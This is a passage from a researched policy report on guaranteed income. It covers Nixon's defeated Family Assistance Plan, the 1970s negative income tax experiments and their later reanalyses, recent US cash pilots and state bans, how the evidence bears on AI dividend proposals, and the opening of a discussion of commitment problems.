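| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic side | Ribicoff, Harris, Long | Anderson, Talmadge, McCarthy, Byrd |
| Republicans | Bennett | Williams, Curtis, Miller, Jordan, Hansen |

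Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota is the clearest case of a liberal voting no. If he had switched, the compromise would still have lost 8 to 5, while three more Republican votes would have passed it 7 to 6 without him. Liberals may have been decisive in November, but most of the opposition in this vote came from the president's own party and from Southern conservatives such as Talmadge and Harry Byrd of Virginia. Moynihan, who had helped design the plan, was not a neutral judge. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books complained that he accused left-wing critics of a radical belief in all-or-nothing solutions but praised Burns, who had committed the same offense.

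Historian Felicia Kornbluh emphasizes the Vietnam War, and the timing partly supports her. Nixon announced on 30 April 1970, the second day of the Senate hearings, that American troops were entering Cambodia. Antiwar Democrats such as McCarthy, who had run for president against the war in 1968, then had even less reason to give Nixon a victory at home. But Senator Williams had attacked the plan with his benefit charts earlier that day, and the South had voted against it two weeks before. The war might explain a few liberal votes, but hardly the conservative ones.

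In *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*, Alberti and Brown quote another historian, Michael Katz, who told them the idea fell victim to "a much larger paradigm shift" toward markets and individual gain. They link this shift to the oil shocks, inflation and unemployment that began in the mid-1970s. That is too late to explain the defeat of Nixon's plan, though it may help explain the defeat of Carter's.

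The sociologist Jill Quadagno instead stresses race and the Southern labor market. Race clearly shaped Nixon's thinking. In the *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, Haldeman (1969) recorded him saying on 28 April that "the whole problem is really the blacks" and that the key was a system that "recognizes this while not appearing to". Long had once called welfare mothers "brood mares". The diary entry is evidence about why Nixon chose his plan, but it does not show why senators rejected it. The plan would have helped many poor whites whom existing welfare left out.

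Zelleke (2019) argues in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan* that race is too narrow an explanation. Almost half of poor Americans lived in the South, and most of those Southerners were white. In her view, Southern employers needed a steady supply of workers, black and white, who could not afford to refuse bad jobs, and a guaranteed income would have let them refuse. Her best evidence is Long's outburst to Finch's successor, Elliot Richardson, "I can't get anybody to iron my shirts!" Long also offered aid to working-age people only if they had a job.

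The 79 to 17 vote fits both accounts, since a member could have opposed the bill for either reason or both. Long's support for wage subsidies that would also go to black workers favors Zelleke's explanation over one based only on race. But Zelleke also notes that he voted to raise the minimum wage, which makes more sense if he objected to paying people who did not work than if he mainly wanted to keep labor cheap.

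Steensland (2006) similarly argues in *Cultural categories and the American welfare state* that scholars have given too little weight to ideas about who deserves help. American programs had separated the "deserving" poor, who could not work or already did, from the "undeserving", who supposedly would not. Nixon's plan put both groups in one system. Pat Buchanan, a Nixon speechwriter, warned in February 1971 that bringing the working poor into welfare risked "dragging back" people who were moving into the lower middle class.

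Long's alternative is the best evidence for Steensland's argument. In April 1970 Long complained that the House bill would cost $4 billion more without solving the problem. By August his staff had drafted a plan that would also cost an extra $4 billion, mostly for day care and jobs, so cost alone cannot explain why he preferred it. The plan kept welfare for single mothers with children under four and offered work to everyone else.

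Steensland's explanation fits less well with the Gallup poll and with the House, which passed the plan twice. It must also account for the 1971 bill, in which the administration tried to restore the old line by creating separate programs for people who could work and people who could not, with the Labor Department running the first. The Finance Committee still rejected the bill, perhaps because parents who could work would have received money before they found a job. In June 1972 Nixon told the committee's Republican members that he liked the general direction of its job-based alternative.

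## What did the negative income tax experiments find?

While Congress argued about guaranteeing incomes, the federal government was already paying for trials to find out how much less people would work if they had an income floor. For decades economists believed that recipients had worked a little less, and many politicians believed that the payments had broken up marriages. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, went back to the original records and found a larger drop in work than economists had believed and little sign of harm to marriages.

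### How the trials worked

Researchers recruited low-income families and randomly assigned some of them to a payment plan. The other families formed a control group, which answered surveys and could still claim ordinary welfare but got no payments from the trial. If only chance determined who got the payments, later differences between the groups should be effects of the payments.

Each plan combined a guarantee level with a reduction rate. The table gives most guarantees as a share of the poverty line.

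| Trial | Years | Sample | Guarantee level | Reduction rate | Length of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 families | 50–125% | 30–70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 families | 50–100% | 30–70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 families | 75–100% | 40–60% | 3 years |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970–82 | about 4,800 families | $3,800–$5,600 for a family of four | 50–80% | 3 or 5 years, 20 for a few |
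| Manitoba, Canada | 1974–78 | 821 couples in Winnipeg, plus other households | C$3,800–C$5,800 for a family of four | 35–75% | 3 years |

The trials covered different groups. The New Jersey trial enrolled only couples with a working-age husband. Every household in the Gary trial was black, and 59 percent were headed by single women. In Manitoba, researchers randomly assigned families in Winnipeg but offered payments to every low-income family in the town of Dauphin, so Dauphin had no control group.

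Seattle–Denver was the most generous US trial. Its lowest guarantee, $3,800, was above the $2,400 in the bill the House passed in 1971. Three of its eleven plans kept paying until a family earned more than the national median of $10,300. The trial also offered many families job counseling and subsidized training, which made its marriage results hard to interpret.

Two trials ran into trouble early. Researchers had picked New Jersey because it had not joined the federal program that gave welfare to families with an unemployed father. On 1 January 1969, a few months after the trial began in Trenton, the state joined and offered generous benefits. Families then had to choose each month between the trial's payments and state welfare. The Manitoba trial had a fixed budget during a period of high inflation, and its money ran out before anyone analyzed the results. It produced no final report, and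 much of its data stayed on paper in a government archive.

The designers also saved money by putting fewer of the poorest families on the most generous plans, where they would have cost the most. A fair analysis therefore has to compare families who had similar incomes before the trial. Early researchers didn't always do this fully.

### How much less did people work?

Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* reports that men in the US trials cut their work by an average of 7 percent and women by 17 percent, figures that the economist Gary Burtless presented at a 1986 conference on the trials. Another economist, Philip Robins, had reviewed the same trials a year earlier and found that husbands worked the equivalent of about two full-time weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less.

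The averages hide large differences. These are the changes in yearly hours for couples, from Burtless for the US trials and from the economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson for Manitoba:

| Trial | Husbands | Wives |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 (1%) | −56 (25%) |
| Gary | −114 (6.5%) | +14 (5%) |
| Seattle–Denver | −133 (7%) | −101 (14%) |
| Manitoba | −17 (1%) | −15 (3%) |

The percentage drops in wives' hours look large partly because few wives had jobs. Only about 15 percent of wives in the New Jersey trial were working when it began, so a loss of 56 hours a year was a quarter of the group's average. Estimates also varied between researchers. For the Gary trial, Robins calculated that husbands worked 35 fewer hours and wives 58 fewer, whereas Burtless estimated that wives' hours rose slightly.

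Three problems could have distorted all of these numbers.

Families dropped out of the experiments unevenly. A family on a payment plan had a good reason to stay if its earnings fell, because its payments rose, while a control family in the same position gained nothing by staying. The paid families who remained would therefore include too many who had cut their work, which would exaggerate how much the payments reduced work. The New Jersey analysts left out most families with incomplete records, along with couples who had separated. That left 693 families, about half of those enrolled, and the analysts used only the middle two years of data.

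Misreported earnings also made the drop in work look larger than it was. With a reduction rate of 70 percent, a family that hid $100 of pay collected an extra $70, but a control family gained nothing by hiding it. Burtless thought underreporting cost taxpayers just as much as a real drop in work. Orley Ashenfelter, who commented on his paper, disagreed, because a national program could check claims against the government's own income records.

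The short length of the trials is harder to correct for. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments, so a permanent guarantee might reduce work by more. But a high reduction rate that lasts only three years encourages people to take time off during those years, when the family loses little income for each hour not worked. Munnell concludes that the trials probably understated the response to a permanent program, particularly for plans with high guarantees and low reduction rates.

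Even modest cuts in work can add substantially to a plan's cost. Burtless used the Seattle–Denver results to simulate national plans and found that couples would lose 40 to 58 cents of earnings for every extra dollar the government paid them, while single mothers would lose 16 to 20 cents. With losses that large, raising a couple's income by $100 could cost taxpayers roughly $170 to $240. This is a stronger argument against a generous plan than the percentage cuts in hours, which seem small.

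The other effects were mostly mild. Families spent the payments much as they spent their other income. They didn't use more medical care, and their measured health didn't improve. Young people worked less, but they spent almost all of the freed time on more schooling. Families receiving payments in Seattle and Denver were also 50 percent more likely to move away, since they could take the payments with them.

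The economists David Price and Jae Song traced the Seattle–Denver families through government records about four decades later. In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018), they found that adults on payment plans earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group after the payments had ended, mostly between the ages of 50 and 60. They were also more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them. Their children did neither better nor worse than the control group's children on any of the main measures, which is evidence against both lasting benefit and lasting harm. The result for adults is less secure, because Price and Song found that the Seattle groups had already differed before the payments began, at least among couples with two or more children.

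### Did the payments break up marriages?

The trials were not designed to study marriage. Most economists expected a guaranteed income to help couples stay together, because existing welfare mainly paid single mothers and a guarantee would pay couples too. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that it had instead led more couples to break up during the first two years of the Seattle and Denver trials.

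The researchers followed 2,770 couples who were living together at the start, whether or not they were legally married. They counted a breakup when a couple separated for at least 30 days and one partner confirmed it. They estimated the rate at which couples separated in each group, so couples who left the trial early could be included for the time they had stayed. They also adjusted for the couple's ages, schooling, income, children and years together.

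In the first results, the yearly chance of a breakup on the lowest guarantee, $3,800, was higher than in the control group by 63 percent for black couples, 194 percent for white couples and 83 percent for Hispanic couples. The estimates shrank as more data came in. Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980), in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, found an increase for black and white couples but none for Hispanic couples. Their final report, in 1983, put the increase at 40 to 60 percent for black and white couples.

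The effect was large because breakups were already common. About 16 percent of white couples in the control group separated within three years, or 5.6 percent a year. For white couples on five-year plans, the estimated effect implied a rate of about 8.6 percent a year.

The least generous plans, however, had the largest effect on breakups, even though they should have kept marriages together. They paid a separated mother of two $3,200 a year, about what she could get from ordinary welfare, so she gained no extra money by leaving, while the couple got something for staying. The most generous plans, which paid a separated mother $5,000, had almost no effect on breakups.

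The sociologists attributed this to how the payments worked. Families on the trial knew exactly what they would get after a separation, received it without a new application and perhaps felt less shame than they would on welfare. Glen Cain, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted this explanation. He argued in *The Income Maintenance Experiments the Issues of Marital Stability and Family Composition* that easier payments might lead a couple to separate a few months sooner but would have little effect on whether they separated at all. He also noted that many mothers already on welfare refused to switch to the trial even when it paid more, because they feared losing Medicaid or housing subsidies. If welfare carried a strong stigma, more of them should have switched.

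Cain and Douglas Wissoker's *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (1988) began by reproducing the original calculation. Averaged over all three ethnic groups and both plan lengths, the increase in marital breakups was only 20 percent, and the sociologists' own numbers gave the same average. The headline figure of 40 to 60 percent came from black and white couples on five-year plans, who were a quarter of the couples receiving cash.

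Cain and Wissoker's most important change was to separate cash from training. Only 518 couples got cash alone, while 963 got cash and an offer of counseling and training. Training could itself encourage a wife to leave, because it might make her less dependent on her husband's earnings. They also dropped couples without children, who could not have claimed ordinary welfare, and used all the years of data instead of mainly the first three. With these changes, couples on cash alone broke up at a rate 13 percent above the control group's. That is about 68 couples per thousand in the first year instead of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

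They also looked at when couples separated. Couples already planning to separate had a reason to do it while the payments lasted, which would make a short trial look worse than a permanent program. Consistent with this, the breakup rate fell by 2.6 percent a year in the control group and by 14.3 percent a year among couples on cash alone. Using a model, they estimated that total breakups among couples on cash alone would be 17 percent above the control group's after three years, 5 percent above after five and 3 percent below after seven.

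Dropout was also a problem here, as about 20 percent of control couples left the study, against 12 percent of couples in the other groups. A wife on a payment plan had a strong reason to stay in the trial after separating, because her payments usually went up. Cain and Wissoker therefore assumed that control couples who left were 25 percent more likely to break up than those who stayed, and that couples on cash who left were half as likely. These assumptions cut the 13 percent difference to 4 percent. The correction is plausible, but nobody observed what happened to the couples who left, so the case against the original finding is stronger where it doesn't rely on this correction.

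Many separations also did not last. Of 624 wives who separated and stayed in the study, 184 went back to their husbands and another 83 remarried. Separated couples who received only cash reunited at a rate 20 to 27 percent higher than that of control couples. When Cain and Wissoker counted these reunions, they found that cash alone made little difference to how much time couples spent together.

Tuma answered an earlier version of this work at the 1986 conference. She accepted that the evidence was not decisive but still found it persuasive. Cain's own figures then showed 17 percent more breakups among white couples on cash alone and 31 percent more among black couples. The sample was so small that only an increase of about 40 percent would have been statistically significant, so an insignificant result did not show that the effect was zero. She objected to splitting the cash group in two,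 which made the samples even smaller, and to treating three-year and five-year plans alike, which she compared to ignoring the strength of a drug. When the sociologists added the New Jersey data, they found significant increases of 25 to 35 percent.

Her point about statistical power is right, and it limits what Cain and Wissoker could prove. The comparison with drug doses is weaker. Once Cain and Wissoker allowed for the passage of time, five-year plans produced slightly fewer breakups than three-year plans. But the 93 couples on 20-year cash plans, the closest thing to a permanent program, separated much more often than the 87 comparable control couples. That difference was not statistically significant either, but a supporter of the original finding could fairly cite it.

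*The Effects of Experimental Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution* (Keeley 1987) also gave the sociologists independent support. It used a different method on the same data and, according to Riddell and Riddell, found a sizable rise in divorce. David Ellwood, a Harvard economist who commented on both sides in 1986, thought the data were too limited for firm conclusions. He would not have separated cash from training, and he suspected that the trial had shown couples a way to part that they would otherwise have taken longer to notice.

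Ellwood's position was the most defensible at the time. The 40 to 60 percent figure was not a sound basis for predicting a national program's effects, but the data could not rule out a smaller rise. By then, politicians had been citing the original finding against guaranteed-income bills for almost a decade.

### What changed in 2025

All of these arguments depended on payments having been assigned at random. Riddell and Riddell checked this with balance tests, which compare the groups before payments begin. If the groups already differ greatly, the program may not be the cause of later gaps between them.

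In Seattle, the paid and control groups differed substantially before the payments began. Husbands in the paid group earned $159 a month less than control husbands with similar expected incomes, when the average was about $392. Their wives also earned less, and both were more likely to be on welfare. The likely reason is that the whole control group joined in December 1970, but half of the paid group joined between August and October 1971, by which time Boeing's near-collapse had pushed local unemployment to about 14 percent. The groups in Gary also differed at the start. Husbands in the paid group were more likely to have jobs, and the local steel industry had mass layoffs during enrollment.

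New Jersey, Denver and Winnipeg passed, so Riddell and Riddell recalculated the results on couples' work there. For New Jersey, they used data from nearly all the families and all three years. For Winnipeg, they digitized paper records from the archive, which raised the number of couples by 65 percent. The table compares yearly hours worked.

| Trial | Husbands, earlier estimate | Husbands, 2025 | Wives, earlier estimate | Wives, 2025 |
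|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 (1%) | no clear change (2%) | −56 (25%) | −86 (36%) |
| Denver | −150 | −173 (10%) | −103 | −101 (21%) |
| Winnipeg | −17 (1%) | −123 (8%) | −15 (3%) | −144 (26%) |

The estimates changed most for Winnipeg, where the old ones were close to zero. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce the old estimates or the sample size of the study they came from. That study had also grouped husbands with single men, who made up about a fifth of its male sample. In the new estimates, husbands worked the equivalent of about three fewer full-time weeks a year, and wives about three and a half fewer.

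The revision changes the other results less. Husbands in New Jersey still show no clear change in hours, though those at the Pennsylvania site cut theirs by about 9 percent. The Denver results nearly match the trial's own final report. For wives in Seattle and Denver combined, Burtless also reported a reduction of 101 hours, but he called it 14 percent because he divided by a higher starting level of work. Part of the gap between "modest" and "large" effects therefore comes from the choice of denominator, so hours are safer to compare than percentages.

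Most people kept working. In Denver, the share of husbands with jobs fell by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 84 percent, and the share of wives with jobs fell by about 6 points, from a base of 29 percent.

The new results cast more doubt than Cain and Wissoker's did on the original finding that the payments increased marital breakups. Riddell and Riddell reproduce a rise of about 4 percentage points when they combine Seattle and Denver. But the rise is 7 points in Seattle, where the groups were unequal from the start, and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in Denver. In Winnipeg, couples who received payments were slightly less likely to separate, but this difference was also insignificant.

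The samples are still small, and the margin of error in Denver allows for a rise in breakups of up to about 6 percentage points, on a base of 27 percent. That is too small to fit the old 40 to 60 percent claim but large enough to matter. The city where the effect appears also varies between analyses. In Cain's 1986 figures, cash alone seemed to destabilize black couples strongly in Denver and not in Seattle, almost the reverse of the new pattern for all couples. The fairest conclusion is that the trials give no good reason to expect a large rise in breakups but cannot settle whether there would be a small one.

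The Winnipeg archive also contained questions about home life that nobody had analyzed. After about two years, wives in the paid group were 12 percentage points more likely than control wives to say they were happy with their marriage, and husbands were 7 points more likely. About 57 percent of control wives were satisfied with their husband's help around the house, and the figure was 15 points higher among wives in the paid group, who also went to church more often. The groups had given similar answers before the payments began, which makes the results more credible. But only about 500 of the 821 couples answered these later questions, and one city's survey is not enough to overturn the US researchers' finding of no effect on psychological well-being or community life.

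The reassessment weakens an argument on each side. Seattle–Denver is no longer proof that a guaranteed income destroys families, since the effect came from a city where the comparison was flawed. Many basic-income advocates cite Winnipeg as proof that people barely cut back on work, but those numbers came from a study that nobody can reproduce. A supporter could still argue that less poverty and happier homes justify a few weeks less paid work a year. That argument accepts that people would work noticeably less, so the supporter would also have to answer Burtless's estimate of how far lost earnings would offset the spending.

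Neither the old results nor the new ones apply directly to an AI dividend. In the 1970s, recipients lost 30 to 80 cents of benefit for each dollar they earned, so the plans reduced both the gain from working and the need to work. A flat payment to everyone would reduce only the need to work. Married women also respond much less to changes in pay now than they did in the 1970s, although Riddell and Riddell point out that those who work few hours, who are the most likely to qualify for support, may still respond strongly.

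A closer test is a recent US trial led by the economist Eva Vivalt, which gave low-income people in two states $1,000 a month for three years and did not reduce the payments as they earned more. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. An AI dividend much smaller than $1,000 a month would probably have a smaller effect, and one paid for life could have a larger one.

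## Did misread evidence help defeat the bills?

The finding that a guaranteed income broke up marriages came too late to defeat Nixon's plan, though a popular account says that this finding, a statistical mistake, frightened Congress into dropping the idea. The Senate last voted on the plan in October 1972, and the sociologists who studied couples in Seattle and Denver first published the finding in 1977. No experiment had issued a final report while Congress was considering the plan. The finding could more plausibly have helped defeat Carter's bill, which he proposed in 1977.

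### The evidence of 1969 and 1970

Nixon's advisers argued over evidence, but much of it concerned an English policy from 1795. That year, magistrates meeting in the village of Speenhamland agreed to top up laborers' wages to a level that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. In April 1969 Martin Anderson, who sided with Arthur Burns against the plan, gave the president a short memorandum about the policy. It consisted mostly of passages from *The Great Transformation* (1944), in which the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that the top-ups let employers cut wages, gave laborers no reason to work hard and left the rural poor worse off.

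The comparison between Speenhamland and Nixon's plan was weak. Speenhamland filled the whole gap between a laborer's wage and the standard, so he lost a shilling of relief for every extra shilling he earned. That made it a better argument against the old American welfare rules than against Nixon's plan, which would have reduced benefits by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned. The economist Mark Blaug had also argued in 1963 that English poor relief was mostly a response to low wages and unemployment, not their cause.

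Nixon announced his plan four months later anyway. Rutger Bregman, who retold the episode in Jacobin, thinks the memorandum pushed Nixon toward stressing work. It may have, but Burns was already demanding a work requirement, and Nixon had conservative voters to think about.

Supporters used weak evidence too. In February 1970 the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal antipoverty agency that paid for the New Jersey trial, released early results while the House committee was finishing its version of the bill. The agency reported no sign that families receiving payments were working less, and some sign that they were working more. The figures covered about 500 families and little more than the first year. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged the conclusions premature.

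Widerquist, in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, blames Congress, which insisted on a preliminary report against the researchers' advice and then complained that it was premature. The auditors were still right that it was premature, because the full New Jersey results showed almost no change in husbands' hours but a drop of about a quarter in wives' hours, which the early report had missed.

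None of this seems to have moved many votes. The House committee approved the bill that same month, but for its own reasons. In the Senate, the charts John Williams used to expose the notches did far more damage to the bill, and they were based on the rules of existing programs, not on an experiment.

### What the marriage finding did to Carter's bill

Carter's officials had promised that their plan would help keep families together. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, told the Senate in 1978 that existing welfare split families, because in many states a father could best feed his children by leaving them. The marriage finding contradicted this argument. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, by then a Democratic senator from New York, chaired the hearings and told Califano that the Seattle–Denver experiment cast "some real doubt" on it. *Do income maintenance programs break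 up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) recounts that Russell Long entered the research into the record.

But the bill had larger problems, chiefly the fight over its cost. Moynihan's hearings on the experiments took place in November 1978, about five months after House leaders gave up on the bill. The finding was at most one more reason for senators to be glad the bill had stalled.

The misread evidence probably did more to stop anyone from trying again than to defeat the bills. The political scientist Gilbert Steiner, who reviewed the testimony four years later, concluded that the finding had persuaded key politicians that no affordable guaranteed income was compatible with stable families.

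Moynihan was the most important convert. "But were we wrong about a guaranteed income!" he wrote. "Seemingly it is calamitous." He cited a 70 percent rise in family breakups from the early results. He had worried about family breakup among the poor since the mid-1960s and had helped design Nixon's plan partly to reduce it, so this result undercut his main reason for supporting a guaranteed income. He still tried to help couples. The welfare law he sponsored in 1988 made every state cover some two-parent families, but it also expanded work and training programs.

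Other writers exaggerated the finding. Martin Anderson, who wrote the Speenhamland memorandum, claimed that over two years breakups had "increased" by 244 percent for white couples, 169 percent for black couples and 194 percent for Hispanic couples. Increases of that size would mean that breakups had roughly tripled, but Cain and Wissoker describe the same early results as a virtual doubling. Anderson had probably taken each group's rate as a percentage of the control group's and reported it as an increase, which would turn a rise of 69 percent into one of 169 percent. The social critic Charles Murray later wrote that researchers had checked the alternative explanations and that none worked, but they had not ruled out the effect of the job training that the trial offered alongside most of the payments.

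### How the work results became a failure

The researchers had expected people to work somewhat less and were relieved that the drop was small enough for the government to afford. Many politicians and reporters treated any drop as a reason to reject the policy. Senator Bill Armstrong of Colorado called the negative income tax "an acknowledged failure". United Press International reported that adults "might abandon efforts to find work", although Widerquist says that work fell mainly because people took longer to find their next job. The economist Gary Burtless later complained that policymakers were impressed by the certainty that redistribution has a price but not by the evidence "that the price is small".

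Nobody had agreed beforehand how large a drop in work would be acceptable, so each side could call the same number large or small. If Congress had set a limit of, say, 10 percent in 1968, the average drop in the US trials would have been within the limit for husbands but above it for wives. Legislators could then have argued about wives' work, which was the real disagreement.

The headlines also reversed the order of importance. The payments were meant to reduce poverty, and hours of work were a side effect that mattered mainly for the cost. Marriage had even less to do with that purpose. Robert Spiegelman, who directed the Seattle–Denver trial, wrote that his team began studying family breakup seriously only after the first results surprised them. Widerquist adds that by the late 1970s the guaranteed-income movement was too weak to answer the bad press.

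Supporters have since made errors too. In his book *Utopia for Realists*, Bregman says that a reanalysis uncovered a statistical error and that divorces had not increased at all. Cain and Wissoker found no such error and objected only to how the sociologists had analyzed the data. The work effect was not negligible either. Widerquist cites a simulation in which a national program reduced work by 1.6 percent, against 4.5 percent in the Gary trial, but the national figure is smaller mainly because the average includes workers who earn too much to be affected. The smaller figure doesn't mean the program would cost less for each family that receives it.

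### Cash pilots since 2018

Newer trials drop the reduction rate and pay recipients a flat monthly amount whatever they earn, usually for a year or two. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 such pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Most provide little evidence about work, because only 30 both assigned the payments at random and published results on employment.

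OpenResearch, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, organized the largest complete trial, which Eva Vivalt led. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* attributes the project to Altman's belief that AI may make some form of basic income necessary. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, enrolled 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month. The smaller payment gave the control group a reason to stay, which the control families of the 1970s had lacked, and 96 percent of participants answered the final survey. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and checked the surveys against state earnings records.

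The payments raised the average household's income by 40 percent. Recipients worked slightly fewer hours and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market than the control group. For each dollar paid out, the household earned about 28 cents less. This loss is smaller than Burtless estimated for couples in the 1970s, as one would expect from a flat payment. The researchers did not find that recipients got better jobs, and they found no net change in marriage or divorce. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second.

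Both camps quote this trial selectively. AEI, a conservative think tank, cites it in arguing for work requirements, which the trial did not test. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024), whose nonprofit runs guaranteed-income programs, accepts that participants worked slightly less but objects to the conclusion that cash makes people "less productive". He is right that the drop was modest, but Vivalt and colleagues looked for other productive uses of the time, such as education or care, and did not find enough to make up for the lost work.

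The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". Some of its evidence only compares recipients before and after the payments. Employment in a Seattle pilot rose from 37 to 66 percent, for example, but many pilots began when the pandemic had left people out of work, so employment would have risen without the payments. In Oakland, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 15 to 26 percent, while the control group's rose from 14 to 18 percent, according to Audacy, so the payments account for at most 7 of the 11 points. The advocates also say that people who cut their hours nearly always gave the time to their families, but Vivalt and colleagues found that leisure grew most and could rule out even a small increase in time spent on child care.

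Opponents of a basic income also have a preferred figure. Corinth and Mayhew report that the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average across the 30 trials but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four largest. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* uses the 3.2-point drop to argue against a basic income as an answer to AI.

The larger trials do deserve more weight. The median trial had 151 recipients and the median control group 175 people. With about half of each group employed, a change in employment of less than about 11 percentage points in a simple comparison of that size could be due to chance, which helps explain why individual results ran from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 20. But the Los Angeles pilot, the biggest of the four, lost touch with 55 percent of its sample. The OpenResearch trial is better evidence than the average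 of all four, and its result is in the same direction.

The newest Bay Area results also come from a small study. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) followed 150 people who received $1,000 a month for two years. At the end, 35 percent of them had more than $500 in savings, against 12 percent of the control group, and they were less likely to be going into debt and reported less distress. The evaluators say that the payments did not detectably reduce hours of work, although some people moved from full-time to part-time jobs. Recipients worked 2.4 hours a week less than the control group at the end of the second year, a bigger gap than in the OpenResearch trial, but the Alameda study was too small to show whether the gap was real.

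Its income figures also suggest some loss of earnings. Recipients were paid $12,000 a year, but after one year their household income, including the payments, was only $8,221 higher than the control group's, so they received nearly $3,800 less from other sources. Part of that gap could be public benefits, which fewer recipients were using, and the figures come from a survey. Other local pilots are too small even for this kind of estimate. KALW's *San Francisco pilot program supporting low-income single mothers releases its findings* (2025) describes one that paid $2,000 a month to ten single mothers.

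A larger sample would not answer every question about guaranteed income. Landry (2024), writing for an institute that supports the policy, warns against treating pilots like drug trials, in which a good result in a small group justifies giving the treatment to everyone. A permanent payment to a whole country could change wages, prices and habits in ways that a temporary payment to a few hundred people cannot.

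### State bans

By early May 2024 Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had banned local governments from running guaranteed-income programs, and Democratic governors had vetoed similar bills in Arizona and Wisconsin. Some of the states with bans had no such programs, according to Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (2024). The OpenResearch results, the best evidence that cash reduces work, came out in July, too late to influence these four bans. Lobbyists from or aligned with the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative think tank, had backed all six bills, Capital & Main reports. A fellow at the foundation told Arizona legislators that pilots would "weaken the workforce".

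Iowa's law also disrupted ongoing research by barring cities and counties from taking part in existing programs after 1 January 2025. Little Village, an Iowa magazine, pointed out that this was four months before a pilot in the state was due to end. The Idaho Legislature (2024) exempted programs that require recipients to look for work, work or train. Russell Long made a similar distinction in 1972, when he offered parents jobs instead of a guaranteed income. Both objected to unconditional payment itself, so a smaller estimate of the drop in work would not have answered their objection.

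A proposed ban on guaranteed income failed in Texas in 2025, where the attorney general had already sued to stop Harris County's pilot. The Economic Security Project says the ban lost support after parents and religious leaders lobbied Republican lawmakers. That year, Tennessee legislators introduced both a ban and a basic-income bill with the alternative title "Protection Against Automation Act".

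The bans apply to cities, counties and other local bodies, so they would not block the main AI proposals. Congress could still pay a national dividend, and a company could still give away its own money. But the bans show that opponents can organize against cash payments before anyone knows how recipients will behave.

### Which AI proposals depend on this evidence?

Evidence about recipients has little bearing on how a company pledge, a compute tax or a token tax would raise money. That depends on whether companies keep the pledge, move their computing abroad or pass the tax on to customers. If the money then pays for schools or medical research, the guaranteed-income pilots are irrelevant.

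The evidence on work matters only slightly for a small dividend from a public fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund for decades, which was $1,606 in 2019. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found no effect on work and another that found a modest reduction. Their average for the four largest pilots implies that a 10 percent rise in income lowers employment by about 1.8 percent. A dividend of Alaska's size would raise the income of a household on $30,000 by about 5 percent, so by that estimate employment would fall by roughly 1 percent. Opponents of such a dividend are more likely to attack its cost. When President Trump proposed giving every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress in 2026, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget objected that it would cost about $1.2 trillion and worsen inflation, according to News From The States'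 *Trump plan to send $5K to every adult projected to cost $1.2T* (2026).

The evidence matters most for a basic income large enough to live on, which some AI leaders propose as a response to lost jobs. But the pilots took place when most people who wanted work could find it, or soon would. Their findings on hours worked apply fully unless AI eliminates a large share of jobs, in which case they will matter much less because many recipients will have no work to give up.

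## Can a promise to share future gains bind those who make it?

Any promise to share AI profits faces a commitment problem, because its maker may later have both the power and a reason to break it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s and have shown that it can undermine even promises made honestly.

### Why a good plan can come undone

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. In their example, a government wants nobody to live there and announces that it will never build dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the dams would be unnecessary. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. The government does what is best at each moment, but the outcome is worse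 than if a law had banned the houses.

The reason is that a policy planned for next year works in two ways:

effect of next year's policy = its effect next year + its effect this year, through what people expect

Someone planning today counts both parts. By next year, what people did this year is fixed, so only the first part still matters and a different policy may look best. Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if each step is still the best choice when its time comes. The plan that is best at the outset often fails this test. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests.

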